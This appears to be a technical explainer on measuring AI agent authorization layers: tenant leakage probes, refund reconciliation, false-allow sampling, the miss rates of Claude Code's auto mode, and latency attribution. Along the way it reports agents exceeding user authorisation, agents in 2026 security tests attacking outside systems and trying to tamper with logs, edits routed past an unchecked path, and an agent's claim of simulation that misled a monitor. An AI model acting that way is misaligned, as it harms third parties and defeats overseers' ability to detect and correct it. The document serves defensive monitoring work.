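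The same thing happened by accident in the hotel experiment. Some agents used a session file from a neighbouring trial, and the server logged their calls under that trial. As a result, Claude appeared to have obeyed a planted instruction in one trial, although another agent had made the call. Baig and colleagues caught the error by comparing timestamps.

The paper identifies other gaps of this kind in the database. A query may filter reservations by hotel but then pull in guest details from a second table without filtering them. In one relationship between tables, 15.72% of rows pointed to another customer's record. An early version of the log named only the first table, so it would have missed such a leak. Software that reuses a database connection can also carry one customer's access over to the next, again without leaving a trace in the log.

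A safer design can make the count less informative. After Baig and colleagues removed the hotel number from the MCP tool, a normal call could no longer name another hotel, so the log contained no attempts. Similarly, if the refund agent's order search covered only the current shop, a wrong number would produce "order not found", and the 50 refusals might fall to zero even if people were still trying to reach other shops' orders.

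### Planted records in test tenants

Planted records can reveal crossings that the check doesn't recognise. The operator creates several test tenants and gives each one a record with a unique string, such as an invented customer name that appears nowhere else. Agents signed in to the other test tenants then try to reach the record through every tool. If the string turns up in their results, data has crossed, whatever the layer decided. The *cross-tenant leakage rate* is:

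leakage rate = cross-tenant probes that returned another tenant's data ÷ all cross-tenant probes

In *Securing the Agent*, Arceo and Narsing (2026) used this measure on a document search system with three test tenants and 100 documents each. They sent 300 cross-tenant probes to each version of the system. Between 98% and 100% of probes returned another tenant's documents when there was no authorization check, and none did when there was one. The unchecked versions leaked because the search ranked documents by relevance and ignored who owned them. A count of refused attempts would have been zero for those versions despite the leaks, since they had no check that could refuse a request.

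Running the probes with the check switched off also shows that the test can fail. Baig and colleagues found that an earlier version of one of their tests had a hard-coded verdict, so it would have passed whatever the database returned.

The test also needs ordinary queries for a tenant's own data, because a system that returns nothing has a leakage rate of zero. Arceo and Narsing tested a search that removed other tenants' documents only after ranking them. It leaked nothing, but as the collection grew from 100 to 50,000 pieces of text, the share of all relevant pieces in its top five results fell from 100% to 0.2%.

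Probes can find leaks only in the places they search. *Burn-After-Use for Preventing Data Leakage through a Secure Multi-Tenant Architecture* (2026) tested what attackers could extract through prompts, and it proposes separate leakage rates for shared logs and database credentials. Caches also need their own probes. *Systematization of Knowledge* (2025), a survey of MCP security, recommends that every component, including the cache, check a token that names the tenant before returning data. To test this, one tenant can request its planted record, and another can send the same request immediately after.

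Session faults may appear only under load. A test that runs one probe at a time would probably have missed the mix-up behind the 14 invented refusals, so the test tenants should send many requests at once through the same servers. It also makes sense to keep a few test tenants in the live system and repeat the probes after each release, because cache settings or shared connections there may differ from those in the test environment.

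## How are unauthorized effects found after execution?

An operator can find unauthorized refunds after they have gone out by running two searches. The first compares the effect record with the authorization layer's admissions to find refunds that the layer never released or that differ from what it released. The second applies the policy again to the calls that the layer allowed, to find false allows. The operator needs both searches because a refund allowed by a badly written rule will match its admission, and a refund that bypassed the layer has no allowed call to review.

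### Matching effects to admissions

The operator starts from the payment company's list and uses the action ID sent with each request to look up the admission behind each refund. A refund is suspect if:

- the layer has no decision on it, or its decision was a refusal
- the permission behind it has already produced as many refunds as it allows
- the amount, the recipient or the order differs from what the layer or a manager approved.

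The payment company lists 50 more refunds in the invented month than the operator can account for. They might trace back like this:

| What the match shows (invented month) | Refunds | Where to look |
|---|---:|---|
| Second refund, resent after the payment company had deleted the key | 3 | Time limit on resends |
| Second refund, resent with a changed or missing key | 22 | Retry code |
| Second refund, released twice by the layer | 10 | The layer's count of uses |
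| No decision, issued from the staff dashboard | 11 | Staff, who can confirm that they issued it |
| No decision, issued with the agent's own credential | 4 | A route around the layer |
| **Total** | **50** | |

The last four are the most urgent, because some program can pay out money with the agent's credential without asking the layer.

Matching each refund to its record finds faults that comparing totals can miss. If 50 refunds went out that the operator had not counted, and 30 that the operator had counted never went out, the totals would differ by only 20. The operator would then look for 20 faults when there were 80.

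Matching by ID alone would miss the six refunds that ran without a valid approval and the two for another shop's order, because all eight have an admission and look finished. If the staff confirm their 11, the month has 47 known unauthorized refunds: 35 duplicates, four that bypassed the layer, and these eight.

The effect record also has to come from a system the agent can't write to. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, also tried to tamper with logs.

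### Effects that land after permission ends

Suppose that at 12:05 a shop withdraws the agent's permission to issue refunds, and at 12:10 the payment company pays one. If the layer admitted the refund at 12:00, the agent still had permission and the admission was valid. If the layer admitted it at 12:06, the withdrawal failed. An operator who compared the time of payment with the time of withdrawal would count both cases the same way.

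The test should therefore use the time of admission. Refunds admitted before the withdrawal but paid after it should be counted separately as *late effects*, to show how much money can go out after somebody has told the agent to stop. The admission and withdrawal times should both come from the layer's own clock, since a two-minute difference between machines could make a late effect look like a failure or hide a real failure.

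Resends are harder to classify. If the layer admitted a refund at 12:00 and the software sent it again at 12:07, the operator's policy must specify whether the 12:00 admission still covers it. Marla and Bhatnagar's rule, which requires current permission for every resend, would make the 12:07 resend unauthorized.

### Reviewing a sample of allowed calls

People can't reread all 95,700 admitted refunds, so they review a random sample. Suppose they read 3,000 and find no false allows. This is weaker evidence than it seems. If one admitted refund in every 1,000 were a false allow, a sample of 3,000 would still contain none about 5% of the time:

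0.999^3,000 ≈ 0.05

So a clean sample of 3,000 rules out, at the usual 95% confidence level, only rates above about 0.1%. In the invented month, 0.1% is about 96 refunds. There is a shortcut for this calculation:

highest plausible rate after a clean sample ≈ 3 ÷ calls reviewed

Lowering the limit from 96 refunds to ten would require reading about 25,000 calls, roughly a quarter of the month's calls. Finding three false allows in a sample of 3,000 would suggest about 96 in the month, but the true figure could be from about 20 to 280.

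These calculations assume that reviewers recognise every false allow they read. If they recognise only 80%, the limit after a clean sample rises from 96 to about 120. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that people checking the company's training environments made similar mistakes, dismissing some correct warnings from automated monitors as false alarms. Planted calls can measure the reviewers' error rate, as they do for approvers.

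Random samples also tend to miss rare faults. A sample of 3,000 would have had a more than 75% chance of missing all eight of the mismatched refunds above. It makes sense to also run a targeted review, perhaps of refunds just under the approval limit and refunds paid soon after a denial in the same conversation. But its results can't be scaled up to all refunds. If reviewers find ten false allows among the 500 most suspicious refunds, it doesn't follow that 2% of all refunds are false allows.

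### Estimating what two detectors both missed

An operator with two ways of finding false allows can use the overlap in their results to estimate roughly how many both missed. In another invented month, an automated scan finds 20 false allows and the shops' bookkeepers find 15, with 10 on both lists, for a total of 25 distinct false allows.

The bookkeepers found 10 of the scan's 20, so they seem to find about half of all false allows. If their 15 are half of the total, the total is 30, and five are still unseen:

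estimated total = 20 × 15 ÷ 10 = 30

Ecologists use this method, called capture–recapture, to estimate animal populations. It works only if the detectors are independent, meaning the bookkeepers are equally likely to find a false allow whether or not the scan found it.

In practice, both detectors will often find the same easy cases, which makes the overlap too large and the estimate too low. Both would notice a $5,000 refund on a $60 lamp but may miss a refund that is $4 too high. Applied to the counts from Anthropic's study of 1,053 testers, where the true total is known, the formula would estimate 978 dangerous commands, with 35 missed by both the testers and the automated check. There were actually 1,053, with 110 missed by both.

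The estimate can also be too high. If the scan looked mainly for wrong amounts and the bookkeepers mainly for wrong customers, they might have only two cases in common, and the formula would give 150. Even with independent detectors, chance can shift an estimate based on such small numbers considerably. When the estimate is five unseen cases, the true number could plausibly be as low as one or as high as 17.

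A shared blind spot is worse than either problem. If both detectors started from the layer's log, neither could find a refund that bypassed the layer, and the estimate would leave out all such refunds.

### Why one automated check has miss rates from 17% to 81%

Instead of estimating false allows in its own product, an operator might use a published error rate. These are usually *miss rates*, which have a different denominator from the sample above:

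miss rate = false allows ÷ all calls that deserved refusal

Suppose a layer correctly refuses 970 calls and allows 95,700, of which 30 should have been refused (invented figures). The miss rate is 3% (30 of the 1,000 calls that deserved refusal), but only 0.03% of the allowed calls are wrong. The miss rate depends heavily on which calls the evaluator counts as deserving refusal, as the figures for Claude Code's auto mode show.

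In March 2026, Anthropic reported that auto mode missed 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what the user authorized. Auto mode checks actions in two stages. The fast first stage missed 6.6% of these actions but wrongly blocked 8.5% of 10,000 ordinary calls. A slower second stage reconsiders what the first one flagged, which cut the wrong blocks to 0.4% but raised the misses to 17%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the check had identified the danger but had mistaken something the user said for consent. For example, asking the agent to clean up a proposed code change doesn't authorize it to overwrite the code's history.

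With only 52 cases, the true rate could be between about 9% and 30%. The cases came from sessions where an Anthropic employee had refused the action or somebody had flagged it later. They therefore exclude actions that nobody noticed, which may also be the hardest for an automated check to find.

An outside test a month later produced a far higher figure. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code 128 routine maintenance requests, such as cancelling old computing jobs or deleting old files. The agent attempted 253 actions that would change something. Of these, 142 fell outside the permitted scope, and auto mode let 115 (81%) of those through.

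The tasks were meant to be difficult. Each request had a clear aim but often left the exact target vague, and the permitted targets were similar to others that the agent was supposed to leave alone. For example, the request "cancel my stale job for ticket 4812" came with a list of similarly named jobs for other tickets. The miss rate ranged from 53% for cancelling jobs to 93% for deleting stored files. Without the file-deletion tasks, the overall rate would have been 64%. Ji and colleagues say that their figure doesn't contradict Anthropic's, because the workloads are so different.

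**Some of the actions never reached the check.** Auto mode allows the agent to edit files inside the project folder without checking, on the grounds that developers can review and undo such edits later. In the test, this folder also contained the lists of live jobs and stored files. When the agent couldn't find the usual command for deleting something, it edited the list instead:

| Actions | Outside the permitted scope | Allowed | Miss rate | Permitted actions wrongly blocked |
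|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Checked by auto mode | 91 | 64 | 70.3% | 31.9% |
| File edits, never checked | 51 | 51 | 100% | 0% |
| **All** | **142** | **115** | **81.0%** | **19.8%** |

The 70.3% better measures the check's judgement, while the 81.0% better reflects what a user would experience in that setting. Many real projects don't keep live records in the project folder, so fewer of their dangerous actions would take the unchecked route.

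**The labels often relied on rules that the check hadn't been given.** A language model labelled each action by comparing it with a fixed list of permitted targets, and a person who relabelled 50 actions agreed on 44. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, ran the same 128 tasks on newer versions of three products. Of the 143 actions outside the permitted scope, 132 broke only rules that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent's tools had returned. For example, one request was to delete old files from a range of tickets. It didn't specify whose files, but the answer key permitted deleting only the user's own.

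It seems reasonable to count these actions against the check even though it never received a rule forbidding them, because a colleague whose files disappear has lost them either way. Anthropic also describes auto mode as treating anything the agent chooses on its own as unauthorized until the user agrees. By that standard, auto mode should have blocked many of these actions without a written rule.

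Yang and colleagues found that, with the original requests, Claude Code's check missed 13 of 24 out-of-scope actions, Codex's missed 78 of 84, and that of Qwen Code, Alibaba's coding agent, missed 28 of 35. They then added a sentence to each request stating what the agent could change, and resubmitted the same actions. Miss rates fell from 67–92% to 8–26%, and all three checks also blocked fewer permitted actions. When the agents redid the tasks from the start with the added sentence, they proposed no out-of-scope actions in 384 runs. A refund agent with a written policy is closer to the case with the added sentence, if its check can read the policy and look up the order.

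A check can misapply the rules even when they are stated. In one run, Codex's check rated 76 of the 84 actions as poorly authorized but still approved 16 of them, usually because it judged the damage would be small or reversible.

A fall in the miss rate can also come from a malfunction. When Yang and colleagues ran Claude Code's check with a stronger model, Claude Opus 5.5, misses fell from 10 of 24 to 1. But the model refused to answer all 197 requests that reached the second stage, and Claude Code treats a missing answer as a block. The check wrongly blocked 134 of 224 permitted actions, up from 23.

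Where a test places its instructions can also affect the results. *Ajar* (2026), a study of defences for agents, prompted Claude to propose particular calls and recorded auto mode's verdicts. Auto mode blocked some of the calls when the instruction was in the system prompt, which the product's developer normally writes, but allowed all of them when the same instruction was in the user's message, presumably because the user then seemed to have asked for them. The test could score only the calls Claude made, so its results for auto mode cover fewer cases than those for the other defences.

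In other tests of auto mode, the AI safety company Apollo Research tried synthetic attacks on the check. The check missed 12% of these attacks at first and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. Anthropic warns against treating 7% as the miss rate on real traffic.

| Test of auto mode in 2026 | Actions that deserved refusal | Missed |
|---|---:|---:|
| Synthetic data leaks (Anthropic, March) | 1,000 | 5.7% |
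| Synthetic attacks, after strengthening (Apollo Research) | not given | 7% |
| Real overreach by Claude (Anthropic, March) | 52 | 17% |
| Vague maintenance requests, newer version (Yang and colleagues, November) | 24 | 54% |
| Vague maintenance requests, all actions (Ji and colleagues, April) | 142 | 81% |

The table doesn't show that auto mode improved between April and November. The 54% covers only actions that reached the check, so the comparable figure is 70.3%. The agent and the labelling method had also changed, and 24 actions are too few for a precise rate. When Yang and colleagues resubmitted the same 24 with the original requests, the check missed 10 in one repeat and 16 in another.

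To find out how many bad refunds its own layer allows, the operator of a refund agent has to label a sample of its own calls, because none of these rates measure that. For each call, the operator has to record whether it reached the layer and whether the layer had the rule it needed.

### Sessions that somebody had already flagged

Anthropic also looked for harm in real use. It had a model grade sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, rating how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting records from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of the sessions where people approved actions by hand and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

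Both percentages are shares of flagged sessions, so the lower one for auto mode may not mean that it prevents harm. As an invented example, suppose each mode had 10,000 sessions, and 63 in each contained serious harm. If the safety systems flagged 1,000 manual sessions and 2,625 auto mode sessions, including all the harmful ones, the shares would be 6.3% and 2.4% even though the two modes were equally dangerous. Outsiders can't rule this out because Anthropic doesn't say what share of each mode's sessions its systems flagged.

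The users may also differ, since people who approve commands by hand may do so because their work is riskier. The sessions also came only from accounts that had agreed to let Anthropic use their data. An operator could make the comparison fairer by grading a random sample of unflagged sessions in each mode and comparing similar kinds of work.

### How the 2026 incidents came to light

Several AI developers and testers found in 2026 that their agents had acted against real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The agents ran without some of the safeguards of released products, so these cases can't show how often a refund agent would misbehave. They are more useful as evidence of how people discover unauthorized effects:

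| Where it happened | First known action | Recognised | What led to the discovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | 25 July | 28 July | An alert about unusual network traffic |
| OpenAI | 11 July | 20 July | An internal investigation and contact with the victim |
| Anthropic, first three cases | April | 24 July | A review prompted by OpenAI's disclosure |
| Anthropic, fourth case | January | August | Gathering records for an outside investigator |

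The UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* describes 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 test runs. The institute had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran, but its general security monitoring detected data leaving through an anonymity network, and staff traced it to one run. They found the full extent only by reviewing all 122 runs with automated scans and expert reading. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project, and the project's maintainer rejected it.

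OpenAI's agents broke into parts of Hugging Face's live systems between 11 and 13 July, according to OpenAI, but Hugging Face knew about the attack first. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, notes that Hugging Face announced on 16 July that autonomous agents had attacked it, and that OpenAI then got in touch to ask whether it was affected. OpenAI learned on 20 July that its own agents were responsible, when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials and heard that they had already been cancelled.

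Victims can't be relied on to notice unauthorized effects. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a search of 141,006 test runs that found three cases of unauthorized access. Anthropic had reached two of the affected organisations, and neither had detected the activity. Until then, Anthropic had generally checked its evaluations afterwards by running automated reviews on a sample of the records.

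That search also missed a case. In its September assessment, Anthropic reported finding a fourth case in a set of records it had overlooked, which came from other tests with internet access. A refund operator can make the same mistake by matching every refund from one payment account and forgetting that the agent can use another.

Anthropic then scanned about 481 million records. A first pass looked for signs of internet access and selected 9.2 million for a model to review. The scan found the same four cases and no others of similar or worse severity. This is some evidence that the scan works, but four cases are a small test, since a scan that caught only half of such cases would still find all four about one time in 16.

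Anthropic also checked which of its monitors would have caught the first three cases. Auto mode would have caught two, blocking 66% of the agent's actions in one and 55% in the other. It would have blocked only 7% in the third, perhaps because that run looked like an ordinary security exercise. A separate monitor that reads records afterwards would also have caught two, including the one auto mode missed. In the case where auto mode blocked 66%, this monitor flagged only about 1% of actions, because the agent kept writing that its surroundings were simulated and the monitor treated this as true. With the agent's reasoning removed, it flagged about 50%. Auto mode doesn't receive the agent's reasoning, so the same text couldn't mislead it. This is a good reason to use detectors that read different information.

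### Time to detection and time to repair

*Time to detection* extends the time to discovery used for tenant crossings to every kind of unauthorized effect. *Time to repair* starts when somebody recognises the effect as unauthorized:

time to repair = time when the operator had fixed the cause and corrected the effects − time of recognition

For the ten refunds that the layer released twice, the dates might be:

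| Event (invented month) | Day |
|---|---:|
| First second refund goes out | 4 |
| Daily match lists it as unexplained | 5 |
| Engineer recognises a fault in the layer and switches off the faulty code | 8 |
| Corrected version goes live | 11 |
| Shops recover or write off the last overpayment | 22 |

Detection took four days and repair took 14. The match found the refund within a day, but nobody read the item for another three days, so running the match every hour would hardly have helped. The engineers fixed the cause in three days, but correcting the overpayments took two weeks.

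A log should therefore record when an alert fired separately from when staff recognized the problem. CyberScoop reports that a monitoring tool flagged earlier activity by OpenAI's agents on 27 June, but the run continued, and OpenAI took the affected internal service offline only after it failed on 4 July. At AISI, staff stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the company changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

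The search method limits how quickly unauthorized effects can be found. If records are matched monthly, a duplicate can go unnoticed for a month. Random review is slower still for rare faults. If reviewers read 3,000 of 95,700 calls, about 3%, a fault that causes one false allow a day will run for about a month on average before a false allow appears in the sample.

The average time to detection includes only effects that somebody has found, so a better search can raise it by finding older cases. Anthropic's longest known delay rose from about three months to about seven when the company found the January case, although its monitoring had improved in the meantime. An operator who matches old refunds for the first time should expect a similar increase, and report cases found by looking back separately from those found during normal work.

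## How is authorization time separated from the time the remote service takes?

If refunds take two seconds longer than they did last month, the cause could be the authorization layer, the payment company, or managers who are slow to answer. The operator can't tell which from the total time, so they have to record when each stage of a call begins and ends.

### Timestamps along one call

Suppose a customer asks for $150 back and the policy requires a manager's approval. The stages might look like this:

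| Stage (invented times) | Ends when | Time taken |
|---|---|---:|
| Preparing the request | The layer has the order details and has put the call in a standard form | 40 ms |
| First decision | The policy check returns "ask a person" | 12 ms |
| Waiting for a person | The manager approves | 240,000 ms |
| Second decision | The layer has checked that the approval and the facts still hold | 10 ms |
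| Recording the admission | The log entry is saved | 6 ms |
| Waiting for a worker | A free process picks up the refund and sends it | 30 ms |
| Remote work | The payment company's reply arrives | 700 ms |
| Verification | A lookup confirms the refund | 150 ms |
| **Total** | | **240,948 ms** |

The layer's own work (the preparation, the two decisions and the recording) took 68 ms in total. The customer waited four minutes, almost entirely for the manager. Excluding that wait, the refund took 948 ms, and the layer accounted for 7% of it.

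The stages of each call should add up to its total. If they don't, the gap needs its own row, because adding it to a neighbouring stage would attribute the delay to the wrong team. The order of the stages also varies between products. The facts behind a decision can change during a long wait for a worker, so some products make the final check only once a worker is free.

One machine should time the short stages with a *monotonic clock*, which only moves forward and ignores corrections to the time of day. Mixing in the payment company's timestamps is risky because the two clocks may disagree. If the company's clock is 50 ms behind and the request takes 20 ms to get there, the refund will seem to arrive 30 ms before the operator sent it. Because one machine does all the timing, the 700 ms of remote work includes the network trip in both directions. The ordinary time of day is good enough for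 timing the manager's wait, since an error of 50 ms hardly matters in four minutes and the software may restart in the meantime.

### Local checks, policy services and models

Preparing, deciding and recording usually happen on the operator's own machines, but the layer may have to query a policy service over the network. The time this takes counts as "deciding" rather than "remote work", because the layer can't release the refund without the answer and a faster payment company wouldn't shorten the wait. Timing the network request and the policy evaluation separately is useful because a slow connection and a complicated policy need different fixes.

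The network can add substantially to authorization time. The gateway in *aiAuthZ* (2026) took 0.006 to 0.030 ms per decision, compared with 53 ms for another system that looks up authorization in a cloud registry. The gateway's time covers only its own processing, so an agent on a different machine would also wait for the network round trip. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) recommends running the decision point next to the agent to avoid this delay. It estimates that a decision made there takes less than a millisecond, while issuing a short-lived credential takes tens of milliseconds.

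More thorough checks take longer wherever they run. Surapani and colleagues expect it to take tens to hundreds of milliseconds to evaluate a policy that depends on the scope of the task and where each argument came from.

If a language model does the checking, a decision can take seconds. The guard model in *SAFETY SENTRY* (2026) needed 1.57 seconds to review each step, while the agent needed 3.75 seconds to produce one. Another guard, Llama Guard 3, took 0.15 seconds but returned only a verdict of safe or unsafe. SAFETY SENTRY also gave a reason and, when it referred a decision to a person, a question to ask them.

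Some layers use a model to check only some calls. *ToolFence* (2026) describes one that releases a call immediately if it matches a plan for the task, and sends the rest to a model. On 200 test tasks, the average task took 10.3 seconds with this layer and 6.31 seconds without it. An average decision time over all calls would describe neither the quick ones nor the slow ones, so an operator should report the two groups separately, along with the share of calls that went to the model. If that share rises, the average decision time rises even though neither kind of check has changed.

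### Why the p95s of the stages do not add up

The *p95* is the value that 95 percent of measurements do not exceed. It is tempting to add the p95 of authorization to the p95 of remote work to get the p95 of the whole call, but the result can be badly wrong. Take 100 invented calls:

| Calls | Authorization | Remote work | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 92 | 5 ms | 100 ms | 105 ms |
| 4 | 200 ms | 100 ms | 300 ms |
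| 4 | 5 ms | 2,000 ms | 2,005 ms |
| **p95** | **5 ms** | **100 ms** | **300 ms** |

The two p95s add up to 105 ms, but the p95 of the total is 300 ms. Each stage is slow on 4% of calls, too few to raise its own p95, but together they slow 8% of calls, enough to raise the p95 of the total.

If the same four calls had been slow in both stages, 96 calls would have taken 105 ms and four would have taken 2,200 ms. The p95 of the total would then be 105 ms, although each stage's p95 would be unchanged. The total's p95 therefore can't be calculated from the stages' p95s alone.

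The sum can also be too high. If six calls in each stage were slow instead of four, still with no overlap, the p95s would add up to 2,200 ms, although no call would take longer than 2,005 ms.

Subtracting percentiles fails for the same reason. An operator who had only the table's p95s for total time and remote work would calculate 300 − 100 = 200 ms for authorization. The actual figure is 5 ms, so the engineers might spend weeks speeding up the wrong system.

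The effect also appears in real measurements, though it is often small. In Fatmi's test of Faramesh, the p95 was 1.70 ms for putting the call in a standard form, 4.35 ms for evaluating the policy and 3.18 ms for recording the decision. These add up to 9.23 ms, but the p95 of the whole decision was 9.61 ms.

Averages do add up if they cover the same calls. In the example, authorization averages 12.8 ms and remote work averages 176 ms, which gives the correct average total of 188.8 ms. But no call took close to 188.8 ms, so the average is a poor guide to what customers experience.

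The safest method is to compute each call's stage times and total time before taking percentiles. The operator can then see which stage took the most time in the slowest calls. Four calls in the example took longer than 300 ms, and remote work took 2,000 of their 2,005 ms, so a faster authorization layer would barely have shortened them.

### Denied calls, retries and human waits

Denied calls never reach the payment company, so most of them finish quickly. Suppose that the 90,000 refunds the layer allowed automatically in the invented month took 800 ms each and the 4,000 it denied took 20 ms each. The average over all 94,000 is 767 ms. If a bad rule had made the layer deny 20,000 of them, the average would have been 634 ms. The product would appear faster only because the layer was denying 16,000 more refunds.

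Some denials are slow, though. The 400 refusals caused by the policy service outage might each have come after a five-second timeout. They are 10% of all denials, so the p95 for denials would then be five seconds. But they are only 0.4% of the 94,000 automatic decisions, so for all automatic decisions, even the *p99* (the value that 99 percent do not exceed) might not reflect the outage.

A quick denial can still add a lot of time to the agent's task. In Palumbo and colleagues' drug-safety test, the layer denied 40 queries across 15 trials because the agent hadn't registered. The average trial took 67.3 seconds with the layer and 59.4 seconds without it, an increase they attribute to the cycle of being blocked, registering and trying again. The added time was about three seconds per denial, most of it probably spent on extra calls to the model. Timing only the policy check would have left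 out nearly all of this delay. In the retail customer-service test, where the layer refused a call in fewer than one trial in ten, the average time hardly changed (63.6 seconds with the layer and 63.8 without).

Time spent waiting for people can determine the p95 for all requests. Managers received 6,000 of the 100,000 proposed refunds. If each of those took longer than every automatic refund, the slowest 6% were all waiting for a manager, so the overall p95 measures how long managers took. If the shops raised the approval threshold so that only 4,000 refunds went to managers, the p95 could fall from several minutes to about a second without any change in the software's speed.

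The measured delay for an approval also depends on when the clock starts. Fatmi had 500 requests wait for the same approval and measured a p95 of 8.4 ms from when the approval arrived to when the requests received it. This figure excludes the time a person takes to answer.

Retries need to be timed both per attempt, which helps to judge the payment company, and per action, which shows how long the customer waited. If a refund's first attempt times out after 30 seconds and the second succeeds in 700 ms, the customer waits 30.7 seconds. Recording only the successful attempt would hide the first 30 seconds. Timed-out attempts should be a separate group, because the 30 seconds is the operator's own limit and the payment company may have needed 200 ms or two minutes. A refund whose outcome is still unknown has no end time, so it belongs with the reconciliation figures.

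### ZeroGate and the cost of preparing early

Doing some of the authorization work earlier can speed up the last step before a call runs. *ZeroGate* (Wang, 2026) tested this with 4,800 writes to Microsoft's Azure cloud storage. An approval service reviewed each exact write and signed a single-use pass that was valid for a few minutes. Just before the write, a local gate compared the pass with the final request, marked the pass as used and saved a record of the admission.

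Half of the writes used an on-demand mode, in which the software requested the pass after a worker had picked up the write. The other half used a prepared mode, in which the software first obtained passes for a batch of 160 writes. Both modes made the same checks and differed only in when the review took place.

Wang timed each write with two clocks. The short one ran from the moment a worker picked up the write until the gate released it. The long one ran from the start of preparation until the software had verified the stored file:

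| Workers | Last step, p95: on demand | Last step, p95: prepared | Full cycle, mean: on demand | Full cycle, mean: prepared |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 25.0 ms | 11.4 ms | 53 ms | 4,257 ms |
| 8 | 45.4 ms | 10.3 ms | 131 ms | 1,577 ms |
| 32 | 334.0 ms | 9.8 ms | 484 ms | 2,013 ms |

With 32 workers, preparing early cut the p95 of the last step by 97%, from 334 to 9.8 ms. But the average write took about four times as long from start to finish, because each pass had to wait while the software prepared the rest of the batch. A report that included only the last step's time would make preparing early look like a huge improvement.

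The record of a single prepared write, from a run with eight workers, shows where the time went:

| Stage of one prepared write | Time |
|---|---:|
| Review and signing | 7.1 ms |
| Waiting, including any time not assigned to a stage | 1,161.9 ms |
| Final check and saving the admission | 6.9 ms |
| Writing the file | 103.0 ms |
| Verification | 16.3 ms |
| **Full cycle** | **1,295.2 ms** |

The authorization work took 14 ms, or about 1% of the cycle, and waiting took 90%. These figures come from one write and may not be typical, but they illustrate why waiting time needs its own row.

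The 97% also overstates what an operator should expect from a better check. The short clock included any queueing at the approval service in on-demand mode, where up to 32 workers were requesting passes while it ran, but not in prepared mode, where any queue had cleared before it started. In both modes, it left out the wait for a free worker. Each worker began a new write only after finishing the last one, so the test can't measure what would happen if requests arrived faster than the system could handle them. The test also used every pass, whereas a real product would spend time preparing some passes for actions that never happen.

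Preparing a pass early makes sense when the details of an action are fixed and something else is delaying it. Wang's example is a finished report waiting for its release time. A refund agent could perhaps prepare a pass while the customer reads a summary of her refund, though any change to the amount would require a new pass. If she is already waiting for the money to go out, the time spent preparing the pass is part of her wait.

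Other ways of saving time can weaken the check. Surapani and colleagues warn that attackers can exploit a layer that skips low-stakes calls, reuses old decisions without considering new context, or checks calls in batches. A sudden drop in decision time is therefore worth investigating, because the layer may have stopped checking something.

### Why the published timings are not comparable

Several studies report that their authorization layer takes only a few milliseconds, but they measure different things:

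| Measurement | Result | What the clock covered |
|---|---|---|
| Palumbo and colleagues, server side | Median 0.19 ms | Evaluating the policy, queueing, and catching up with the agent's recent actions |
| Palumbo and colleagues, client side | Median 0.72 ms | All of that, plus the trip to the server and the code on the agent's side |
| Xu and colleagues | Mean 0.92 ms, p95 1.41 ms | Issuing, preparing and committing one use of a permission in CapLease |
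| Fatmi | Median 2.24 ms, p95 9.61 ms | Putting the call in a standard form, evaluating the policy and recording the decision |
| Wang, prepared mode with 32 workers | Median 6.5 ms, p95 9.8 ms | Rebuilding the final request, checking the signed pass and saving the admission |

The figures of 0.19 for Palumbo and colleagues' layer and 9.8 for ZeroGate don't show that the first is 50 times as fast, because 0.19 is a median and 9.8 is a p95. ZeroGate's figure also includes saving a permanent record of the admission, but leaves out the original review, which had already happened. CapLease's 0.92 ms covers only the counting of uses, because CapLease relies on another component to decide whether the action is allowed.

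The test conditions also differ. Palumbo and colleagues ran 32 agents at once on eight airline tasks, and Fatmi used a single workstation with 256 policies. None of the figures in the table includes the time the remote service takes to do its work or a person takes to decide.

The client-side median reported by Palumbo and colleagues is 0.53 ms higher than the server-side one. The trip and the agent's code didn't necessarily add 0.53 ms to a typical call, because the difference between two medians, as with other percentiles, isn't always the median difference. To find the time added to a typical call, they would have to subtract the server-side time from the client-side time for each call.

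Throughput figures have the same problem. Palumbo and colleagues' layer made about 24,000 decisions per second, and CapLease completed 4,650 operations per second. The Palumbo test replayed recorded requests against a fixed history, so the layer didn't have to keep up with new events. Each CapLease operation changes a permanent record.

Judging roughly from the table, a local check based on fixed rules usually takes around 10 ms or less, far less than a model call that takes seconds. If a similar layer in a live product takes 500 ms, the operator should probably look for a network request, a queue or a model in the decision path before trying to speed up the rules.

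### What Amazon's gateway metrics leave mixed together

Many teams will want to start with the timings that their software already produces. AWS's *Setting up CloudWatch metrics and alarms* defines three for AgentCore Gateway, a service that passes agents' calls on to tools:

- **Latency** runs from receiving the request until the gateway starts to send a response.
- **Duration** runs from receiving the request until the gateway sends the last part of the response.
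- **TargetExecutionTime** is the time taken to run the tool behind the gateway.

The obvious calculation is:

time outside the tool = Duration − TargetExecutionTime

Latency is a worse starting point for subtracting the tool's running time. If a tool sends its answer in pieces, the gateway may pass on the first piece before the tool finishes, and the result could be negative.

The result includes the time spent on the policy decision, but it can also include time spent checking the caller's identity, converting the request into the tool's format, waiting in a queue and sending the response. AWS's definition doesn't make clear whether the network trip to the tool counts as part of the tool's time or the gateway's. An operator can treat the result as a rough upper limit on decision time, but an increase doesn't prove that the policy check has become slower.

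AWS publishes the average, minimum, maximum, p50, p90 and p99 of each timing. Subtracting one p99 from another gives the same kind of error as in the example of 100 calls. Subtracting averages is safer, but only if both cover the same calls. Suppose 90 allowed calls take 220 ms each, of which the tool takes 200 ms, and the gateway refuses another 10 calls in 15 ms each. If the refused calls count towards Duration but have no tool time, the average Duration is 199.5 ms and the average tool time is 200 ms, so the subtraction gives −0.5 ms for the gateway.

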